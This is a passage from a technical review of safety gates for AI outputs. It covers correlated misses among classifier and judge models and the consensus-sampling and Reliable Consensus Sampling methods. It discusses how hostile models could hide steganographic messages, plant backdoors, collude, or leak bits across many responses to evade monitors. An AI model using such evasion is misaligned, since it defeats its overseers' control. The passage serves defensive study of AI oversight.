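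A gate whose classifiers only score finished outputs avoids this problem. If each classifier gives an output the same verdict whether or not the others are present, an engineer can run them separately on the same outputs and count exactly how many the veto would block. But if the system also adds safety instructions to the prompt or changes how the model writes, the engineer has to test the whole system together.

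The guard model let through 3% of attempts in the main test but 19% with a second type of attack, so a joint miss rate measured on one type of harmful output may greatly underestimate the rate for another.

### Similar errors across language models

Researchers found shared errors in reward models before they studied judges. In the 2023 experiments described earlier, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, but the models in them still shared some errors. Two larger studies in 2025 compared models from many developers.

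Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They used results from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 13% | 33% |
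| Same wrong answer, measured | 42% | 60% |
| Increase if the developer is the same | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if the base architecture is the same | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last three rows come from a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor separately. On HELM, high accuracy had a much larger effect than a shared developer. Choosing the best model from each of several companies therefore does not ensure that the models make different mistakes.

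This measure does not work for safe-or-harmful verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on the same output are always the same. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also covers yes/no answers:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the real ones. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option. With plain verdicts, observed agreement is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong. For Haiku and Opus on the dangerous actions, observed agreement is 89.3% and expected agreement is 81.2%, so their similarity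 is 0.43. This similarity equals the correlation between their misses because the two models have the same miss rate.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. If the same is true of safety classifiers, replacing them with more capable ones will help less than their separate miss rates suggest. For example, if two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful outputs and their misses have a correlation of 0.25, both miss the same 3.25%. If newer versions each miss 5%, the joint rate falls to 1.4% at the same correlation, but only to 2.6% if the correlation rises to 0.5.

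A judge built on the same model as the generator may be too lenient towards the generator's harmful outputs. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade answers from other models without showing them the correct answers. Every judge gave higher grades to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. The grades were for correctness, so applying this result to harmful outputs is an inference.

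### When at least one model is right

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote among all 15 got only 84.3% right. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so several weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

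Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote cannot pick out a single correct model, but a veto lets any one model block an output. If each question were a harmful output and each correct answer a correct verdict, 15 models, each with a veto, would miss only 1.6% of the harmful outputs.

The same veto would work badly for safe outputs, which pass only if all 15 models are right. All 15 were right on 95 of the 305 questions, or 31%. If they made errors at the same rate on safe outputs, the veto would block 69% of them. Shared errors would reduce the number of safe outputs blocked, because if the models erred independently, all 15 would be right only about 1% of the time.

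Giving 15 models a veto is an extreme case, especially as the weakest was right only 57.7% of the time. An operator could give a veto to a few strong models instead, but strong models tend to make the same mistakes. Manrique and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy gave similar answers, whichever company had developed them. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

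Models also fail together on medical questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three models on 200 radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. All three models chose the same wrong answer 5.9% of the time. When they received the same retrieved reference text, the figure was 6.5%, a difference of about one question. If a veto relied on such models, their unanimous approval would not be enough to show that an output is safe.

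### Difficulty or a shared way of working

Classifiers may miss the same outputs because those outputs are hard for any classifier to judge, or because the classifiers work in similar ways and so make the same mistakes. Adding a different kind of classifier should help with mistakes that come from this similarity, but much less with outputs that are hard for every kind.

The joint miss rate of two classifiers can't show whether they fail together because some cases are hard for both or because they share a blind spot. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions and jointly missed 5.2%. These rates would result if 21% of the actions were hard, each judge independently missed about half of those, and neither missed anything else. They would also result if both judges had the same blind spot covering 4.8% of the actions and erred independently on the rest. Only a larger set of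 judges could distinguish the two explanations, because four such judges would jointly miss about 1.3% if difficulty were the cause and 4.8% if it were the blind spot. Yang's four judges had miss rates too different from one another for this comparison to be conclusive.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure difficulty separately. For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action as harder if more of the other checkers missed it, then calculated how much of the pair's excess joint misses this score explained. With the other two judges as the checkers, the score explained 54% of the excess when escalations counted as catches and 62% when they counted as misses. Adding the rules as a third checker lowered these figures to 32% and 48%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions judges find hard.

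This method can also classify an action as hard only because the judges share a blind spot. If all four judges miss one kind of dangerous action, that includes the two used to measure difficulty, so the action will appear hard even if another kind of checker would catch it easily.

Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this problem by measuring how often each request got a harmful answer from the model with no safeguards. Accounting for this rate reduced the average correlation between pairs that excluded the guard model by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation under a second statistical method. On Llama-2, a model that refuses harmful requests much more readily, the first method reduced the correlation by only 34%. Goel and colleagues studied general knowledge and reasoning, and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

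These percentages cannot be averaged because Yang explains excess joint misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed explain a correlation, and Goel and colleagues compare similarity across questions. Each result also depends on the models and tasks studied.

Yang's rules are the best evidence that difficulty depends on the kind of checker. On the three original collections, the actions that judges missed were not noticeably harder for the rules to catch. This resembles Littlewood and Miller's model, in which each development method has its own difficulties. On the RedCode snippets, however, some harmful material was hard for both the rules and judges. When escalations counted as catches, difficulty explained 76% to 91% of the excess joint misses of the rules and a judge.

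Yang also tested whether judges share a blind spot for commands disguised by encoding or indirect wording. Among actions of similar difficulty, pairs of judges jointly missed disguised commands less often than other actions, the opposite of what a shared blind spot would cause. However, no pair had more than three joint misses on disguised commands, so this is only weak evidence against a shared blind spot.

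Wrong labels can look like shared errors too. Every model failed on five of the Colombian law questions, but one of these required a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed point of legal doctrine. Similarly, if people had wrongly labeled two of the seven actions that both the rules and Opus missed, correcting those labels would lower the joint miss rate from 1.3% to 0.9%. An engineer should have people recheck every joint miss before deciding what caused it.

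A better experiment would train several kinds of classifier on the same examples, train copies of one kind on different examples, and test them all on the same carefully labeled outputs. Researchers could then see whether misses overlap more when classifiers share a design or when they share training data. Yang's judges were all general-purpose chat models, so the study also doesn't show how much the misses of specialized guard models would overlap.

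## Requiring agreement among the generating models instead

Even a varied set of classifiers gives no protection against harm that does not show in the output. A model could hide a message in the seventeenth letter of each sentence, a form of steganography. It could also write a working program with a security flaw that only an attacker knows how to use.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir argue that better classifiers cannot fully solve this problem. They cite Fred Cohen's 1987 work on the limits of detecting computer viruses, and recent methods for hiding messages in text so that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish it from a model's ordinary text. These results concern the hardest cases, and classifiers can still catch carelessly hidden messages and familiar security flaws.

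Consensus sampling compares how likely several generating models are to write an output, instead of inspecting the output itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model would write the whole output, even if another model wrote it. If one model was likely to write an output and the others would almost never write it, the output is suspect, even if nobody can find anything wrong with it.

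### How consensus sampling works

The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The probability that model i gives output y is pᵢ(y). The operator sets R, the maximum number of rounds.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives y.
3. Let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities and g(y) the average of the s lowest.
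4. Release y with probability g(y)/f(y), and stop if it is released.
5. Otherwise start a new round. After R rounds without a release, abstain.

The division in step 4 cancels the advantage a hostile model would gain by making a harmful output more likely. The first step produces y with probability f(y), and the system accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so a round releases y with probability f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y). If the hostile model raises f(y), the output appears more often, but the system accepts it less often when it does. Each round takes one generated output and k probability calculations.

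### The guarantee and its proof

Let U be the set of harmful outputs, whatever they are, and let a model's risk be its probability of generating something in U. Kalai and colleagues prove that q(U), the probability that the system releases a harmful output, is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

The proof takes three steps. First, a given output y has a chance of g(y) in each round, so its chance over R rounds is at most R × g(y). Second, take any s of the models and call this group S. The s lowest probabilities cannot average more than the probabilities of the models in S, so g(y) is at most the average of pᵢ(y) over S. Third, adding this up over every harmful output gives

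q(U) ≤ R × (1/s) Σ_{i in S} pᵢ(U).

This holds for every group of s models, including the safest one. Nobody has to identify the safe models or define which outputs are harmful.

If Z is the sum of g(y) over all outputs, each round releases something with probability Z, so over R rounds the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. More rounds reduce abstentions but weaken the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can lower either the abstention rate or the worst-case multiple of the safe models' risk without raising the other.

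### An example with three models

Suppose three models can each produce one harmful output and two safe ones. Models 1 and 2 are safe, Model 3 is hostile, and the operator sets s to 2.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all | Average of two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Safe A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.27 | 78% |
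| Safe B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.347 | 0.27 | 78% |

If the system released the output of a randomly chosen model, that output would be harmful 31% of the time. Classifiers that cannot detect the harm would not change this rate, no matter how many candidates they compared.

With consensus sampling, Z is 0.01 + 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.55. With three rounds, the system abstains 0.45³ = 9% of the time and releases the harmful output 0.91 × 0.01/0.55 = 1.7% of the time. The guaranteed limit on that risk is 3%, three times the safe models' average risk of 1%.

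With one round, the harmful rate falls to 1%, but the system abstains 45% of the time. With ten rounds, it almost never abstains, and the harmful rate is 1.8%, well below the 10% that the guarantee allows. The guarantee can therefore be much looser than the actual risk when the safe models agree closely.

### Compared with a classifier gate

When s is 1, the system judges each output by the lowest probability any model gives it, much as the classifier gate uses the highest risk score. The guarantee is useful as long as at least one model is safe. But like one bad classifier, one hostile model can force the system to abstain, by giving zero probability to everything the other models might write.

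The strictest setting is also not always the safest. In the example, setting s to 1 makes the system abstain 70% of the time and release the harmful output 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% when s is 2. Model 3 assigns the safe outputs low probabilities, so the system usually rejects them and tries another round, which gives the harmful output another chance to be released. If Model 3 assigned all its probability to the harmful output, the system would abstain 97% of the time and everything it released would be harmful. The guarantee would still hold, because the system would release the harmful output on just under 3% of prompts.

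The classifier gate needs at least one classifier that does not understate the harm for every harmful candidate, whereas consensus sampling needs models that rarely generate harmful outputs, even if none of them can recognize one. Its guarantee is therefore strongest for harms that a safe model would almost never produce by accident. If a safe model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing text containing a particular hidden message, ten rounds would raise the limit to only one in 100,000.

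Ordinary mistakes and jailbreaks are too common for this guarantee to be of much use. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai suggested that current models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and multiplying that by ten gives a bound of 50%. Security flaws that safe models often write by accident pose the same problem. The method is much better suited to secret entry points that only an attacker would add.

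An operator could combine the two methods by running classifiers on each output that consensus sampling is about to release. A veto can only reduce an output's chance of release, so the guarantee still holds, even if the system uses its remaining rounds after a veto. If the system instead collected N outputs from separate runs and picked the one with the lowest risk score, the limit would be N times higher. No study in this literature appears to have tested either combination.

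### When safe models rarely agree

Unlike a classifier gate, which abstains when every candidate looks too risky, consensus sampling abstains when the models would have written different things. It may therefore answer a factual question but refuse a harmless request for a poem. It also rejects most outputs that only one model was likely to write, including excellent ones. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a lone outstanding model could also be the hostile one.

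They measure agreement by overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any model in a group gives. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never write the same thing have an overlap of 0. If more than half of the models are safe, the abstention rate is at most

(1 − Δ/s)^R,

where Δ is the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 safe models. In the example, that means Models 1 and 2, whose overlap is 0.99. With s at 2, the system therefore abstains at most 13% of the time, whatever Model 3 does.

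Real models may overlap far less, especially on long outputs. Suppose two safe models differ only in how often they choose one punctuation mark over another, 60% of the time for one model and 40% for the other. Their overlap is 80% for a text with one such choice, but only about 4% for a text with 100 independent choices. At the 4% overlap, with three models and s at 2, the abstention limit would be 94% for three rounds. Getting it below 10% would take about 104 rounds, and the guarantee would then allow about 104 times the safe models' risk. Overlap may fall more slowly in practice, because a model that starts with one convention tends to keep to it.

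Consensus sampling grew out of a method for avoiding copyright infringement, described in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). The method combines models trained on separate data, so that ideally only one of them has seen any given work. One experiment combined two language models token by token, each trained on a separate part of the text collection C4. The combined model predicted text somewhat better than either model alone, so requiring agreement on each token is compatible with good text.

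However, a limit on each token weakens over a long output. If the combined model can exceed a safe model's probability by a factor of 1.25 at each token, it can exceed it by a factor of about five billion over 100 tokens. The limit still protects against forbidden text if the safe model's chance of writing that text falls faster than this factor grows. The averages in the experiment suggested that it does, but only under assumptions that *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* acknowledges will not strictly hold. Kalai and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that even models trained in the same way can have little overlap on long outputs.

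They suggest building systems whose models agree more. For example, several large models could each write a short hint for one small model, which would then write the answer. The small model is probably not capable enough to hide a message, and its answers to different hints may be similar enough to overlap. They present this as a direction for research and did not test it.

### Hidden messages over many prompts

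Consensus sampling also limits how much information a hostile model can hide in one response. Kalai and colleagues show that, with R rounds of sampling, the system behaves as if the safe models had written R outputs and the hostile models could only influence which of them it released, or whether it abstained. Those R + 1 possibilities can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2 bits for three rounds.

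These leaks add up across responses, so a thousand responses could carry 2,000 bits, enough for about 250 characters of ordinary text. The copyright method has a similar weakness. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet that method's guarantee and still let users copy works word for word, because the guarantee covers a single prompt, not a series of them. An operator worried about hidden messages would therefore have to limit the total number of responses as well as the number of rounds.

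### Models that share a flaw

The guarantee depends on the assumption that s models are safe. Suppose Model 2 in the example were also hostile, with the same probabilities as Model 3, and the operator still set s to 2. The system would release the harmful output 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a random pick among the models. Requiring agreement makes the outcome worse here because the hostile models agree with each other.

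The method is well suited to stopping backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a secret trigger, if the models come from separate sources, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of them. It is poorly suited to stopping universal jailbreaks, because the same prompt works on many models. The operator also faces a tradeoff in choosing models, since similar models overlap more but, like similar judges, are more likely to share faults.

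The method also needs access to each model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. The reported probabilities must be the ones the model actually uses. The system can check that the probabilities for the next token add up to 1, but the proof does not cover a hostile model that reports false ones.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. The method, which first appeared in December 2025, runs the same R rounds but keeps each rejected output and its chance of acceptance. If every round fails, it takes the s rejected outputs with the highest chances of acceptance, or all R outputs if R is less than s. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, then releases the output with the largest total.

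This last step can favor a hostile model, because the highest probabilities may come from that model. In the three-model example, the total is the highest single probability, which is 0.90 for the harmful output and 0.50 for each safe one. The system therefore chooses the harmful output whenever it is one of the two outputs it compares. This raises the rate of harmful releases from 1.7% to about 8%, above the 3% limit that ordinary consensus sampling guarantees.

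Cui and colleagues prove a guarantee with an extra term for this risk, equal to the chance that all R rounds fail times the chance that the fallback is harmful. They argue that the term becomes negligible as R grows, but that happens only when ordinary consensus sampling would rarely abstain. The new guarantee is therefore weakest on the prompts where the method makes the most difference.

They tested both methods in a simulation. They based the safe models' probabilities on three Qwen models' outputs for collections of harmful requests, and altered these probabilities to imitate hostile models. The next table shows their averages. The hostile share is the total minus the two rates they report, assuming the total includes abstentions.

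| Setting | Method | Output from a safe model | Output from a hostile model | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Hostile minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half hostile | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half hostile | Reliable version | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Hostile models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
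| Hostile models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that their version is safer because far more of its outputs come from safe models. That is true of the outputs users receive, and the difference is largest when the hostile models collude. But across all prompts, their version also releases more outputs from hostile models, about twice as many in two of the three settings. The original method's abstentions are worth keeping where one harmful release could be disastrous.

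The experiment also measured which model wrote each output, not whether the output was harmful. A hostile model can write something harmless, and a safe one can make a dangerous mistake. The results therefore show how the methods choose among simulated models, but not how much harm either would prevent.

Two extensions make the method more practical but bring back the need to judge outputs. The first acts only after an evaluator finds a released output unsafe. It then excludes from similar tasks the model that gave that output the highest probability. In the simulation, this identified hostile models with about 90% accuracy. The second is for models that do not reveal their probabilities, and has each model score how strongly it supports an output. Cui and colleagues propose this version but do not test it, and the proof for consensus sampling does not apply to these scores because a model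 can give full support to any number of outputs.
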